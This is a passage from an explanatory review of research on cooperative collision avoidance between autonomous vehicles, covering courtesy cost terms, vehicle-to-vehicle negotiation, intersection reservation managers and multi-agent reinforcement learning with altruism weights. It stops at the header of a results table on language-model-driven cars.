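A planner that minimises total harm and delay has to decide how much weight to give each person's safety and time. In Moran and Lasser's patent, a car caught between two others chooses its speed to minimise its own damage in some versions and the combined damage to several vehicles in others. The two goals can lead to different actions, as they do for C in the queue.

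Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, propose a compromise. Their automated car minimises

own cost + λ × inconvenience to the human driver

The weight λ sets how courteous the car is. The inconvenience is the human driver's cost under the car's plan minus their cost in a better alternative, with a minimum of zero. The three alternatives considered are that the automated car is absent, does everything it can to help, or carries on as before.

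Whether the courtesy term gives an automated car a reason to help depends on the alternative against which its behaviour is compared. Suppose C is automated and B has a human driver. If the alternative is that C carries on as before, standing still causes B no inconvenience, so the term gives C no reason to move. If the alternative is that C does everything it can to help, standing still counts as an inconvenience because B could have escaped if C had moved.

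Sun and colleagues tested the second kind of comparison on a simulated two-way road. An obstacle blocks the automated car's lane, so the car must use the oncoming lane to get past. A human driver is approaching in that lane, and another car is waiting behind the automated one. With a high enough λ, the automated car backs up to block the car behind until the human driver has passed, then goes around the obstacle.

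The automated car, as the third agent, keeps the car behind out of the human driver's path. The researchers measured the human driver's costs rather than collisions, so the simulation does not show that this prevented a crash. The automated car also did not account for the effect on the car it blocked. Reversing towards another vehicle could itself cause a collision, and the researchers concede that the manoeuvre may not be practical on real roads.

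Some evidence suggests that human drivers also behave courteously. Sun and colleagues fitted two models to 100 recorded lane changes on a Californian highway, one with the courtesy term and one without. On another 53 lane changes, the courteous model matched the drivers' paths more closely and left more space for the driver behind. But the researchers doubt that imitating people is the right way to set λ, because people may want automated cars to drive differently from how they drive themselves. They also did not solve how to be courteous to several people at once.

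### The helper's risk and liability

A car that makes room may put its own passengers at risk for the benefit of strangers. Wartnaby and Bellan list the danger of exposing an "innocent" cooperating vehicle to undue risk among the problems that such systems must solve. Their own cost function shows how it can arise. The cost of a collision between vehicles A and B is proportional to

(difference in velocity)² + (speed of the slower vehicle)²/4

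Hitting a stationary vehicle at 15 m/s has a collision cost of 225. Sideswiping a neighbour that is also travelling at about 15 m/s, with a velocity difference of 2 m/s, has a cost of about 60. If those were the only options, the car would sideswipe its neighbour. For their first examples, Wartnaby and Bellan set the collision costs to zero so that a car would not do this instead of waiting for cooperation.

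They also gave collisions between cooperating cars a somewhat lower weight than collisions with human-driven ones, so, all else being equal, the system would choose to hit a cooperating car rather than a human-driven one. They did not try to justify this or build in ethical rules. The weighting could discourage people from buying cooperative cars.

An empty car can accept more risk because it has no passengers to protect. Sun and colleagues suggest making automated cars more courteous when nobody is on board. This could apply often, since Waymo's cars were empty in almost half of their police-reportable crashes in the IIHS study. But an empty car that moves into another vehicle's path still endangers the people in that vehicle.

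One of the RSS rules proposed by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues requires a car to avoid an accident if it can do so without causing another. This resembles the test for real help, but the rule's short form does not specify whether it covers accidents that would not involve the car itself. *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety* (2020), which translates RSS into a formal logic of obligations, leaves the rule out because it is too vague to formalise.

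The other RSS rules would treat the forms of help differently. A car that drops back gently and is hit from behind would normally not be at fault, because the following driver should have kept a safe distance. A car that swerves into the next lane to clear an escape path could be at fault for cutting in recklessly. If C crossed the stop line on red and caused a T-bone, it would have taken priority it did not have. But RSS is a proposal for assigning responsibility, and courts do not have to follow it.

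Under the common law of countries such as the United States and Britain, people generally have no duty to rescue strangers, but those who choose to help can be liable if they do so carelessly. The closest everyday case is a driver who stops and waves another into traffic, and American courts have disagreed about whether that driver is responsible if a crash follows. If the helping vehicle is automated, the claim might be against its manufacturer or operator, since its software selected the manoeuvre.

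Any such claim would depend on what each car knew and what the other cars had told it they planned to do. The plans for Multi-Car Collision Avoidance included a log that insurers could use to reconstruct events. If a helping car caused a new collision, the log would need to include the predicted crash it was trying to prevent, because the damage would be evidence only of the crash that happened.

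## How vehicles agree on who moves

When one vehicle makes room for another, both have to act on the same plan. Wartnaby and Bellan's cars could get stuck competing for the same gap because nothing determined which should go first. Vehicles can settle the order in three main ways.

| Method | What settles the order | Main ways it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Watching each other | Each car predicts the others from their movements and adjusts its own speed | Two cars make the same guess, or one cannot see the other |
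| Negotiating by radio | One car makes a request and another accepts it | A message is late, lost or false, or traffic changes after the agreement |
| Reserving space | A computer at the intersection gives each car a path and a time | A car breaks down where others are due to pass |

### Reading intentions from motion

Suppose two cars approach the 2 m conflict zone of the stop-sign example on crossing roads, each 30 m away and travelling at 10 m/s. If neither changes speed, they enter the zone together after 3.0 s. If one signals that it will yield, then brakes at 2 m/s² for one second and holds 8 m/s, it arrives after just over 3.6 s, as the other car leaves. But if both slow down this way, they arrive together again.

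Mavrogiannis, DeCastro and Srinivasa (2020), in *Implicit Multiagent Coordination at Unsignalized Intersections via Multimodal Inference*, simulated cars that use their speed to settle the order. No car knows where the others are heading or how fast they prefer to drive. Each car simulates the possible combinations of routes and speeds and groups the results by the order in which the cars pass one another. With four cars, the other three have 27 possible combinations of routes. The car then gives each order a probability p, which is lower if the cars would come too close, and chooses the speed that minimises

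uncertainty = −(sum over all orders of p × log p)

With logarithms to base 2, two equally likely orders give an uncertainty of 1. If slowing down makes one of them 90% likely, the uncertainty falls to 0.47. The car therefore prefers speeds that make it clear who will go first.

In the tests, two, three or four cars drove straight across an intersection without signals, at preferred speeds of 5 to 10 m/s. Grouping predictions by crossing order reduced collisions by 95% with two cars, 65% with three and 66% with four, compared with cars that made similar predictions but did not group them. In one four-car run, the cars that grouped predictions had formed a clear order within 3 s, while the comparison cars approached in pairs and collided.

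Mavrogiannis and colleagues then replaced one car with an inattentive one that kept its preferred speed and ignored the others. With three or four cars in total, their method still led to fewer than half as many collisions as the comparison methods. With two or three cars, those with information about where the others were heading tended to collide more often than those without it, perhaps because uncertainty led to more cautious driving.

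All the cars could see each other perfectly, and they held a constant speed once inside the intersection. The experiment therefore shows how attentive cars can coordinate around an inattentive one before entering, but not how they would respond to an unexpected event halfway across.

### Eight cars without messages

Prediction becomes much harder as the number of cars grows. Lin's (2026) University of Glasgow thesis, *Safety-Critical Decision Making and Coordination for Autonomous Vehicles in Mixed Traffic*, studies eight cars that approach an intersection together, two from each direction. Each car chooses one of 15 combinations of acceleration and steering at each of nine steps, so there are about 10⁸⁵ possible joint plans.

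Lin's method avoids searching all of them. Each car first works out a cautious path for itself and the others, assuming every other car holds its speed. In a simple situation, it plans its best response to the others' cautious paths. In a more complicated one, it assumes the others will respond in that way and plans around their responses. It also ignores cars whose predicted paths stay at least 5 m from its own, which usually leaves three or four of the other seven to consider.

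The car chooses its actions with a tree search, which tries many sequences and concentrates on the promising ones. Lin compared the method with a tree search alone and with two methods from game theory. The Nash method looks for a set of plans in which no car could do better by changing only its own plan. In the Stackelberg method, a leader chooses first and the others respond.

| Method | All straight: runs with a collision | All straight: cars across in time | Half turning left: runs with a collision | Half turning left: cars across in time |
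|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin's method | 0% | 97.6% | 0% | 95.3% |
| Tree search alone | 17.5% | 79.7% | 22.5% | 65.1% |
| Nash | 27.5% | 65.9% | 35.0% | 53.1% |
| Stackelberg | 35.0% | 47.1% | 47.5% | 34.7% |

The thesis's abstract puts the other methods' collision rates at 15% to 35%, which fits the first scenario but not the second.

The share of cars that crossed in time matters because cars can avoid a collision by getting stuck. In one run with the tree search alone, six of the eight cars had stopped or were moving at less than 1 m/s. With Lin's method, one car almost stopped while others went ahead, and the whole group then cleared the intersection.

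The zero-collision results are limited evidence of safety in general. Lin ran each scenario 40 times, and 40 runs without a collision are compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 7%. The starting positions varied by at most 5 cm, so the runs repeated almost the same scene. All eight cars also used the same planner and had perfect information about each other's positions and speeds.

In a further test, simulated human drivers replaced four of the cars, and the collision rate stayed below 2%. These drivers ranged from cautious to aggressive, but they followed the same kind of formula that the automated cars used to predict them, so real drivers would be harder to predict.

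### Four classes of cooperation by radio

Cars that cannot see each other's movements can cooperate by radio. *Vehicular Cooperative Maneuvers* (Häfner, Ott and Schmitt, 2023) describes the four classes of cooperation defined by SAE International, which sets technical standards for vehicles.

| Class | What vehicles exchange | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A: status-sharing | Their current position and movement | A car reports that it is braking |
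| B: intent-sharing | What they plan to do | A car broadcasts its path for the next few seconds |
| C: agreement-seeking | Proposals and responses | A car asks another to open a gap |
| D: prescriptive | Instructions that the recipient must follow | A traffic-management computer gives each car a time to cross |

Vehicles can seek agreement implicitly or explicitly. In the implicit form, which Wartnaby and Bellan's cars used, a car infers agreement from changes in the others' plans. In the explicit form, vehicles negotiate a particular manoeuvre, and none of them starts it until all have accepted. Explicit negotiation takes more messages but leaves less room for misunderstanding.

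The US standard uses explicit negotiation, while a European draft relies on sharing planned and desired paths. Häfner and colleagues expect several systems to coexist, and suggest that every connected vehicle at least broadcast its intentions for the next 3 to 5 s. This would make even cars that cannot negotiate easier to predict.

Instructions can also change who is responsible for a crash. Häfner and colleagues cite German rules for automated valet parking, which make the infrastructure provider liable if a car crashes while following the car park's instructions. Liability is less clear if one car crashes because it relied on a message from another.

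### Request, reply and cancellation

Molina-Masegosa, Avedisov and colleagues (2026), in *When Cooperation Should End*, describe an explicit negotiation in full. A car on a highway wants to change lanes and needs the car behind the intended gap to slow down. All cars already broadcast their intentions at least once a second. The negotiation then has four steps:

1. The car that wants to change lanes sends a request every 0.1 s. It gives up if nobody accepts within 1 s.
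2. The other car accepts by sending a response every 0.1 s, or declines by continuing to broadcast its ordinary intentions.
3. The first car sends a confirmation. The helper then brakes at 2 m/s² for 1 s and holds its new speed, while both cars keep reporting that the manoeuvre is under way.
4. The first car changes lanes once the gap is large enough and the move is safe. Both cars then return to broadcasting their intentions.

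If the car ahead of the helper keeps its speed, the helper opens 9 m of extra space in 5 s. The cars must plan to finish within 5 s of the first request, but they have another 3 s in case of delays. A failed manoeuvre can therefore occupy them for up to 8 s.

Traffic may change during that time. For example, the lane that looked faster may slow down, so the first car no longer has a reason to move into it. Without cancellation, the helper may keep holding a gap that no car will use. In the new design, the first car sends a cancellation message every 0.1 s until the helper replies or time runs out. The helper stops slowing down when it receives the message and becomes available to other cars.

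Molina-Masegosa and colleagues tested cancellation on a simulated 5 km highway with three lanes in each direction. It halved the average time cars spent on manoeuvres that failed or were cancelled. In medium and heavy traffic, cars started 20% to 30% more manoeuvres, but they completed only 5% to 7% more at densities of 20 to 35 vehicles per kilometre of lane. Many of the additional attempts failed, and cars cancelled more manoeuvres than had failed without cancellation.

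The study measured completed lane changes and did not report collisions. Ending failed manoeuvres sooner could still improve safety, because a car that slows to open a gap may be hit from behind. But the rule for cancelling would need to change for an emergency. A driver who needs an escape path still wants it when the other car can no longer provide it safely, so the cars would have to cancel when the plan became dangerous, even if both drivers still wanted it to succeed.

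The timing would also have to be much tighter. In the earlier queue example, the front car could have as little as 0.5 s to start moving. With messages up to 0.1 s apart, a request, a response and a confirmation could take 0.3 s of that.

### Planning as a group

Cars can save time in an emergency if they have already agreed to cooperate. *Cooperative Collision Avoidance for Autonomous Vehicles Using Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Liu, 2021) proposes COCOA, a method in which automated cars drive in groups called coalitions and share information. If one member detects that a misbehaving vehicle is about to cause a collision, all the members look for a set of actions that keeps them from hitting that vehicle or each other.

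Suppose a car drifts into the middle of three lanes. The car already there may need to move left, which is possible only if the car on its left slows down. If these two cars planned separately, both might slow down or both might hold their speed. If they form a coalition, they can choose their actions together, even though the drifting car takes no part in the agreement.

COCOA plans first for each vehicle and then for the coalition. If there are several coalitions, their leaders work in sequence to remove conflicts between their plans. This avoids a single large calculation covering every car, but earlier plans may use space that a later coalition needs. The coalition must also predict the misbehaving car's movements correctly, because a plan that works while the car is drifting may fail if the driver suddenly swerves back. Liu tested COCOA in traffic simulations, which cannot show how well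 it would predict real drivers in such moments.

### Late, lost and false messages

An agreement becomes less reliable as the traffic it was based on changes. Häfner and colleagues therefore suggest that cars finish negotiating within 1 s. Manufacturers could relay messages between cars that have a mobile connection but no V2V radio. However, a message that passes through several companies' servers may arrive too late.

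Repeating messages makes up for most losses. Cui and colleagues measured losses of up to 5% on moving vehicles. If each message has an independent 5% chance of getting lost, a request, a response and a confirmation all arrive on the first attempt 86% of the time. Otherwise, at least one car has to wait for another copy. Losses are often not independent, though, since a truck that blocks one message may also block the next.

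However often two cars repeat their messages, they cannot both confirm that they have agreed, because the last message always goes unacknowledged. A safe procedure therefore has to work even if one car wrongly treats the agreement as in force. In Molina-Masegosa and colleagues' design, the car changing lanes waits until there is enough space. If its confirmation never reaches the car making room, no gap opens and the first car stays in its lane. If a cancellation is lost, the car making room holds the gap for longer than necessary, until the time limit ends the manoeuvre.

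Each negotiation message also includes both cars' identities and the manoeuvre's number, start time and intended finish time. A car can use these details to avoid mistaking an old confirmation for a new one.

False messages are harder to deal with. Connected vehicles sign their messages digitally, using certificates that show the sender is a legitimate participant. This helps keep out unauthorised senders, but a certified car can still send false information if it has a faulty sensor or a hacked computer.

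A vehicle can often use its own sensors to check a warning about a stopped vehicle, but it cannot check another vehicle's commitment to a future action in the same way. If a car commits to stopping in 3 s, a camera can show only whether it has started to slow. Häfner and colleagues therefore expect cooperative manoeuvres to need protection beyond certificates, and in 2023 they knew of no peer-reviewed study of the subject.

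One proposal is to borrow from research on Byzantine faults, in which a participant in a network can behave in any way, including by sending different partners conflicting messages. A faulty car might tell one neighbour that it will yield and another that it will go first. Methods from this field can help the non-faulty cars agree on what it said, but cannot ensure that it acts accordingly. The other cars still need to monitor its movements and leave room to brake.

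### Reserving space and time

An intersection manager can replace negotiation between individual cars. *A Multiagent Approach to Autonomous Intersection Management* (Dresner and Stone, 2008) proposes a computer that takes reservations from approaching cars. Each car sends its expected arrival time and speed, its size, its acceleration and braking limits, and the direction in which it will leave.

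The manager divides the intersection into a grid of square tiles and simulates the car's journey across it. At each moment, it checks whether the car would occupy a tile that another car has already reserved for that moment. If there is no conflict, it reserves the tiles and sends a confirmation that specifies how the car may accelerate. Otherwise, it rejects the request, and the car slows down and sends another request. No car may enter without a reservation.

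A car 4 m long crossing a 2 m tile at 15 m/s occupies the tile for 0.4 s, say from 10.0 to 10.4 s on the manager's clock. If a second car requests entry at 10.3 s, the manager rejects the request. If the second car slows slightly and requests entry at 10.5 s, it can enter 0.1 s after the first car leaves. In practice, the manager also reserves a margin around each car to allow for small errors.

The rule is first come, first served, according to when requests arrive. This can cause a problem within a lane, because a car further back may reserve tiles that the car at the front needs. The manager therefore estimates how far away each car is:

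distance = arrival speed × time until arrival

After the intersection manager rejects a car's request, it also rejects requests from cars further back in the same lane until it accepts one from that car or a closer one. A car stopped at the line has an estimated distance of zero, so no car behind it can reserve first.

Lost messages cause delay but not collisions. If a request or confirmation gets lost, the car has no permission to enter and tries again. The manager keeps the tiles reserved once it has sent a confirmation, even if the confirmation never arrives.

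The system can also accommodate human drivers by operating ordinary traffic lights. While a light is green or yellow, and for a short time after it turns red, the manager keeps automated cars off the paths that human drivers might take. This leaves fewer tiles for automated cars, so the system has little advantage over ordinary traffic lights when many drivers are human.

### When a car breaks down in the intersection

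The reservation system saves time by letting cars pass very close to each other. A car would normally detect such a pass as an imminent collision, so cars approaching or inside the intersection ignore what their sensors detect there and rely on the intersection manager. This is dangerous if one of them suddenly stops.

*Mitigating Catastrophic Failure at Intersections of Autonomous Vehicles* (Dresner and Stone, 2008) simulates crashes at an intersection used by autonomous vehicles. In each run, the researchers chose a random point in the intersection and drew one line through it in each direction. The first car to cross either line stopped instantly and stayed there. Any car that touched a crashed car also stopped instantly and counted as crashed. The simulation then continued for 60 s.

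The researchers tested intersections with three to six lanes in each direction and published results for three and six. Traffic was close to the system's capacity. They repeated the tests with simulated human drivers in 5% of the vehicles and a third as much traffic. The table gives the average number of crashed vehicles, including the first.

| Response to the first crash | 3 lanes, all automated | 6 lanes, all automated | 3 lanes, 5% human | 6 lanes, 5% human |
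|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.9 | 90.9 | 19.3 | 49.3 |
| No new reservations, and no car receives a warning | 2.63 | 3.23 | 2.23 | 2.35 |
| Same, but 20% receive a warning | 2.44 | 3.15 | 2.07 | 2.29 |
| 40% receive it | 2.28 | 2.90 | 1.91 | 2.07 |
| 60% receive it | 1.89 | 2.69 | 1.72 | 1.98 |
| 80% receive it | 1.71 | 2.30 | 1.46 | 1.65 |
| All receive it | 1.36 | 1.77 | 1.22 | 1.50 |

Without any response to the first crash, about 90 other cars crashed at the six-lane, fully automated intersection, and some were still crashing a minute later. When the manager stopped granting reservations, the average fell to 2.2. Most of the benefit therefore came from keeping new cars out, which needs no emergency broadcast because a car without a reservation must stop anyway.

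The broadcast helped the cars that already had reservations. When every car received it, the average number of other cars that crashed fell further, to less than one. The first car was the only one to crash in 60% of the runs with six lanes and 75% of those with three.

Partial reception helped much less. With six lanes, the difference between no cars and 20% of cars receiving the warning was within the margin of error. Even with 40% receiving it, the number of additional crashes fell by less than a quarter as much as it did with full reception.

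Fewer vehicles crashed in the tests with human drivers. Dresner and Stone suggest this was because the manager left more space for human drivers, who also did not drive blindly into the intersection. The lighter traffic probably also contributed, so the results do not show how much safer it is for drivers to keep watching the road.

The researchers also summed the squares of the crash speeds as a rough measure of damage. With six lanes and only automated cars, ceasing to grant reservations reduced this total by a factor of more than 25, and a warning that reached every car halved what remained. Without the warning, damage accumulated for about 3 s as if the manager had done nothing, because the cars arriving during that time already had reservations.

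All these results assume that the manager learns of the crash immediately. In further tests, each second of delay did about as much harm as 20% of the cars missing the warning, and the two effects were additive. If the manager took 2 s to notice the crash and half the cars missed the warning, the result would be about as bad as if 90% had missed an immediate warning.

### Why every car should not stop

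Dresner and Stone decided that telling every car to brake to a stop would be less safe, because cars that would otherwise have left the intersection could stop inside it and become obstacles.

A car travelling at 15 m/s with its front 20 m from the far side of the intersection will be completely clear in 1.6 s if it continues. If it brakes at 6 m/s², it stops after 18.75 m, still inside the intersection and perhaps across another car's path. Braking for a crashed car is most dangerous when that car is at the edge of the intersection, where few others would have hit it anyway.

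The emergency message therefore affects cars differently depending on where they are. Cars that can stop before the intersection stop, even if they have a reservation. Those already inside keep going, but start using their sensors again and brake if they detect an imminent collision. The most helpful manoeuvre for a third vehicle inside the intersection may be to leave quickly. Dresner and Stone do not give crash counts for a version in which every car stops, so the argument against that version rests on this reasoning.

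They estimate that the system as a whole would reduce collisions at intersections by more than 80%. They start from a 2002 report that attributed over 95% of crashes to driver error. If automated driving eliminated those crashes and each remaining crash involved 3.23 vehicles instead of one, the number of crashed vehicles would fall by about 84%. The estimate is optimistic because it assumes that the software never causes a crash.

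The simulated crashes were also simpler than real ones. Every crashed car stopped dead, whereas a real impact can push a car into a neighbouring lane, as happened to the Waymo car in Phoenix. The researchers did not test a burst tyre, locked steering or a stuck accelerator. A false emergency broadcast could also cause sudden braking, so the researchers suggest coding the signal to prevent fakes.

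### Planning an escape before anyone enters

When a car breaks down, the others may have too little time to agree on what to do. In *Evasion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles at Intersections*, Au, Fok and colleagues describe a car that loses power in the middle of an intersection. An approaching car could avoid it by turning right while two others drive on. But if the approaching car wrongly expects one of those two to turn left, it may turn left itself and hit that car. A slower vehicle may also occupy the space it needs, leaving it nowhere to go.

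Their manager therefore plans the escape before it admits a car. It simulates possible failures, such as a burst tyre, a stuck accelerator or a loss of power, at every moment of the planned crossing. For each failure, it looks for a plan in which every other car either continues on its path or steers in one of seven directions and brakes. If it finds a suitable plan for each failure, it reserves the extra tiles and admits the car. Otherwise, the car must wait and send another request.

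Different escape plans can share tiles, because the manager will carry out only one of them. The search can still become large, since four cars with eight options each have 4,096 possible combinations, and eight cars have almost 17 million.

The researchers demonstrated the idea with two small robotic cars. When the first car stopped in the intersection, the second ran into it. In another run, the first car reported its failure, the manager sent an escape plan, and the second car turned left and avoided the collision. The test shows that the messages and steering can work together, but it did not require several cars to escape at once.

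The guarantee covers only one failure at a time, and only if that failure is on the manager's list and the manager detects it quickly enough. It does not cover a car that is too close to avoid the first impact. Reserving escape space also lets fewer cars cross at once, which reduces the system's main advantage, shorter delays. In earlier simulations, reservations had cut delays to about a hundredth of those at traffic lights and stop signs. Au and colleagues did not measure how much of that saving would remain, and left the question to later work.

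## Training driving agents to help one another

The cars in the previous section follow planning methods that engineers wrote. Driving software can also learn how to interact with other cars by practising in a simulator. What it learns depends on the rewards used in training, and rewarding a car only for its own trip gives it little incentive to help others.

### Self-interested cars in Nocturne

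*Nocturne* (Vinitsky, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2022) presents a simulator built from 134,453 short recordings of traffic around Waymo's cars. Each simulated car starts where a real car did and has eight seconds to reach the real car's final position. It can see up to 80 m within a 120-degree field of view, which other vehicles can block. The simulator has no traffic lights, so most scenes are roundabouts, car parks, main roads and intersections without signals.

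The researchers trained the cars by reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results, and gradually learns to choose actions that earn more. Each car earned rewards for approaching and reaching its own destination. A car that collided left the simulation and earned nothing more.

After three billion training steps, 71.7% of the cars reached their destinations in new scenes, and 20.3% collided with another vehicle or the edge of the road. Of the cars that learned by copying recorded human drivers, 38.2% collided. Replaying the human drivers' recorded paths produced collisions for 4.9% of vehicles, probably because of errors in the recordings and maps.

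Vinitsky and colleagues then counted, for each car, how many other vehicles' recorded paths crossed its own. About a quarter of vehicles had at least one crossing. With more crossings, the collision rate rose sharply and fewer cars reached their destinations. The researchers conclude that the cars had learned to get where they were going but did badly when this required coordination.

Crossing paths are also more common in busy scenes, where there are more objects to hit, so the pattern does not prove that self-interested rewards caused the collisions. The figures are for the method as of 2022, and later agents with far more simulated practice have collided much less often.

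### A reward that counts other vehicles

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several cars learn at the same time. This is harder than training one car because each car's surroundings change as the others learn. A car may learn to rely on a gap that its neighbour later stops leaving. *Social Coordination and Altruism in Autonomous Driving* (Toghi, Valiente and colleagues, 2021) deals with this by training one car while the others keep their current behaviour, then copying the improved software to every car and repeating the process.

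They also change the reward so that it includes what happens to other vehicles:

reward = own result × cos φ + others' results × sin φ

The angle φ comes from psychology, where it measures how much weight people give to their own interests and to other people's. At 0° a car counts only its own result, at 45° it counts its own and the other cars' results equally, and at 90° it counts only the others'. A car at 0° is called egoistic, and a car with a larger angle is called altruistic.

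Suppose a car on a highway can keep its speed or slow down to let another car merge. If it keeps its speed, it scores 10 and the merging car scores 2. If it slows down, it scores 8 and the merging car scores 7.

| φ | Reward for keeping its speed | Reward for slowing down | What the car does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 10.0 | 8.0 | Keeps its speed |
| 10° | 10.2 | 9.1 | Keeps its speed |
| 30° | 9.7 | 10.4 | Slows down |
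| 45° | 8.5 | 10.6 | Slows down |

The car slows down when 5 × sin φ is greater than 2 × cos φ, which happens above about 22°.

A very large angle can make the car give up too much for a small gain to another car. Suppose the car could also stop completely, which would give 0 points to itself and 7.5 to the merging car. Above about 86°, it would choose to stop, giving up all its own points to gain the other car half a point. When Toghi and colleagues trained cars with many different angles, an angle between the two extremes gave the lowest combined rate of crashes and failed merges.

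The angle plays a similar role to the weight λ in Sun and colleagues' courteous car. Unlike that car, a trained car does most of its computing in advance, over thousands of practice drives, and needs little on the road. A later version of the software took 33 ms per decision on a computer small enough to fit in a car, but it chose only the general manoeuvre and left the steering and braking to a separate controller.

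The full reward also counts nearby vehicles more than distant ones, and the researchers can give human-driven and automated vehicles different weights. The cars receive a bonus when the merging car gets onto the highway, and this bonus influenced training about ten times as much as anything else. The cars therefore learned to help with one task that the researchers had chosen, which is easier than recognising for themselves when another vehicle needs help.

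### Opening a gap for a merging car

In the main test, four automated cars and 20 simulated human drivers travel along a highway while another car approaches on a ramp. The researchers chose the starting positions so that the merge would be difficult without help and no automated car could open a gap alone. Each automated car repeatedly chooses to speed up, slow down, change lanes left or right, or carry on. The automated cars share what they see by radio, but not what they plan to do.

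During training, the automated cars learned to take different roles in making room for a merging car. The researchers call the automated car that meets the merging car the guide vehicle. It slows down and then moves left to leave a space, while the automated cars ahead speed up. In one recorded run, the guide vehicle was later blocked by a human driver in its new lane and moved back to the right to regain speed.

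In *Altruistic Maneuver Planning for Cooperative Autonomous Vehicles Using Multi-agent Advantage Actor-Critic* (2021), by Toghi, Valiente and colleagues, the guide vehicle changed lanes when the lane to its left was free. When human drivers filled that lane, it stayed where it was and slowed down, which held back the traffic behind it. The merging car typically travelled about 450 m when the automated cars were altruistic and about 220 m when they were selfish.

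The weight a guide vehicle gives to other people's interests also affects how long it helps. In *Cooperative Autonomous Vehicles that Sympathize with Human Drivers* (Toghi, Valiente and colleagues, 2021), a guide vehicle that gave human drivers a high weight held back traffic until the merge was complete, while one that gave them a lower weight braked briefly, then accelerated past the merging car. The merge succeeded in both cases.

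When all the automated cars were selfish, most merges by a simulated human driver failed. The next table compares two other cases from *Social Coordination and Altruism in Autonomous Driving*.

| | Only the guide vehicle is altruistic | All automated cars are altruistic |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in which the merge failed | 74.4% | 12.2% |
| Runs with a crash | 74.5% | 12.8% |
| Average distance travelled | 268.5 m | 334.4 m |

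The first two rows are almost identical because a failed merge counts as a crash. Cars in this simulator cannot stop on the ramp or the highway, so a car that finds no gap hits the barrier at the end of the ramp. A real driver could often brake and wait. The results are therefore good evidence that the helpers opened a gap, but weak evidence that they prevented collisions between vehicles.

When Toghi and colleagues tried different ways of describing the traffic to the software, merges failed in 1.7% to 5.0% of runs, but 8.3% to 10.4% of runs had a crash. At least 5% of runs must therefore have included a crash that was not a failed merge. Some of these could have been rear-end collisions behind a slowing guide vehicle, but the totals do not separate crashes by type.

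In the comparison between one helper and several, the lone guide vehicle did poorly partly because the researchers deliberately built scenes that no single helper could solve. In an ordinary merge, one driver who slows down is often enough.

### Aggressive and cautious drivers

*Learning-based social coordination to improve safety and robustness of cooperative autonomous vehicles* (Valiente, Toghi and colleagues, 2022) repeats the experiment with three kinds of simulated human driver and adds a highway exit. Aggressive drivers follow 0.5 s behind the car ahead and ignore how their lane changes affect others. Cautious drivers stay 3 s behind and change lanes only when this barely affects anyone.

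The researchers also added a safety filter. Before a car acts, the filter predicts the time to collision over the next few steps. If this time falls below a set limit, the car instead takes the best action that passes the check.

The benefit of altruism, measured as the difference in crash rates between selfish and altruistic cars, grew as the human drivers became more aggressive. A likely reason is that cautious drivers already leave room for a merging car. The altruistic cars learned to accelerate out of the way among cautious drivers, but among aggressive ones the guide vehicle had to slow down and hold back the traffic. The safety filter does not explain the difference, because both the selfish and the altruistic cars had it.

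The same pattern appears when only one automated car is altruistic.

| Simulated human drivers | Runs with a crash, one altruistic car | Runs with a crash, all automated cars altruistic |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 24.1% | 0.2% |
| Moderate | 17.4% | 0.1% |
| Cautious | 2.3% | 0% |

The very low crash rates in the last column depend heavily on the software's design, as well as on altruism. Valiente and colleagues trained five versions of the software in the same situations, and their crash rates among aggressive drivers ranged from 31.2% to 0.2%. The second-best version had a similar design to the best but no safety filter, and it crashed in 3.1% of runs.

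Cars that had trained only among cautious drivers did worst when they met aggressive ones, probably because they had learned to expect others to yield. Training among moderate drivers, or a mixture of all three kinds, prepared the cars better for unfamiliar traffic.

The result for aggressive traffic is the most encouraging but the hardest to apply to real roads. The formula that controls the simulated drivers has no reaction time, so a driver 0.5 s behind the guide vehicle starts to slow as soon as the guide vehicle does. A real driver might need 1.0 s to react, so each car would have to brake harder than the one ahead, as in the line of cars described earlier. The formula also assumes that aggressive drivers are comfortable braking at 12 m/s², which is more than ordinary tyres can provide. The simulation could therefore miss rear-end collisions that a real guide vehicle would cause by slowing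 down.

### Dense city traffic

Highway merges involve vehicles moving in roughly the same direction. At intersections and roundabouts, many paths cross, and a car that helps one neighbour may get in another's way. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *COIN*, train cars for this kind of traffic. The study appeared in March 2026. Each car tries to increase the sum of two quantities:

own reward + average reward of all cars

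Because the second part is an average, helping one neighbour adds little to a car's reward when many cars are present. If a car gives up 2 points of its own reward to help others and 20 cars are present, the others must gain more than 42 points in total before helping is worthwhile, ignoring any difference in how the two parts treat future rewards. Under Toghi and colleagues' formula at 45°, they need to gain only a little more than 2. COIN therefore gives cars a reason to avoid blocking the whole intersection, but less reason to give up reward to help one driver.

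When many cars interact, it is also hard to tell which car's actions led to a good result. If ten cars cross smoothly, one may have made this possible by waiting while the others drove on. During training, COIN estimates how much a car's action helped by comparing two predictions of how well the group will do, one that includes the action and one that leaves it out.

COIN uses information about every car during training, but each trained car drives using only its own observations. It controls its steering and speed directly instead of choosing from a short list of manoeuvres. In simulated intersections, roundabouts and bottlenecks, COIN was safer and more efficient than the rival methods at several levels of traffic. Small robots also followed the learned paths in a model intersection. All the vehicles were automated and trained together, so the tests did not include human drivers, whose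 unpredictability makes mixed traffic difficult.

### Language models that talk to each other

The cars in these studies learn to help through their movements, while those in *CoopReflect* (Cui, Tang and colleagues, 2026) learn to help by sending each other messages in English. Large language models, the kind of software behind chatbots, control the cars and write the messages. Cui also led the earlier Coopernaut study, in which cars shared compressed sensor data. Plain language could in principle reach human drivers as well, and cars from different manufacturers would not need the same data format.

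Every half second of simulated time, each model receives a written description of what is visible from its vehicle, along with any messages from the last two seconds. It reasons about the situation, then chooses a command such as "go", "stop" or "slow down" and writes a message to the others.

After a failure caused by poor cooperation, the models discuss it. Each reviews a few moments from its own drive, especially those just before the collision. One proposes a joint strategy, and the others comment on it and revise it. Each model then writes down what it has learned, and these notes become part of its instructions for the next drive. The models themselves do not change. They could practise up to 60 times in each scenario and start afresh up to three times if their notes became muddled.

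The table gives the collision rates in six scenarios. In the first three, a stopped truck blocks the test car's view of another vehicle, but the truck can detect that vehicle and send messages. In the last three, two moving vehicles have to agree on which one makes room. "Learning alone" means each model reviewed its own failures without discussing them.

| Scenario | Untrained, silent | Untrained, talking | Learning alone, silent | Learning alone, talking | Learning together, talking |
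|---|---|---|---|---|---|
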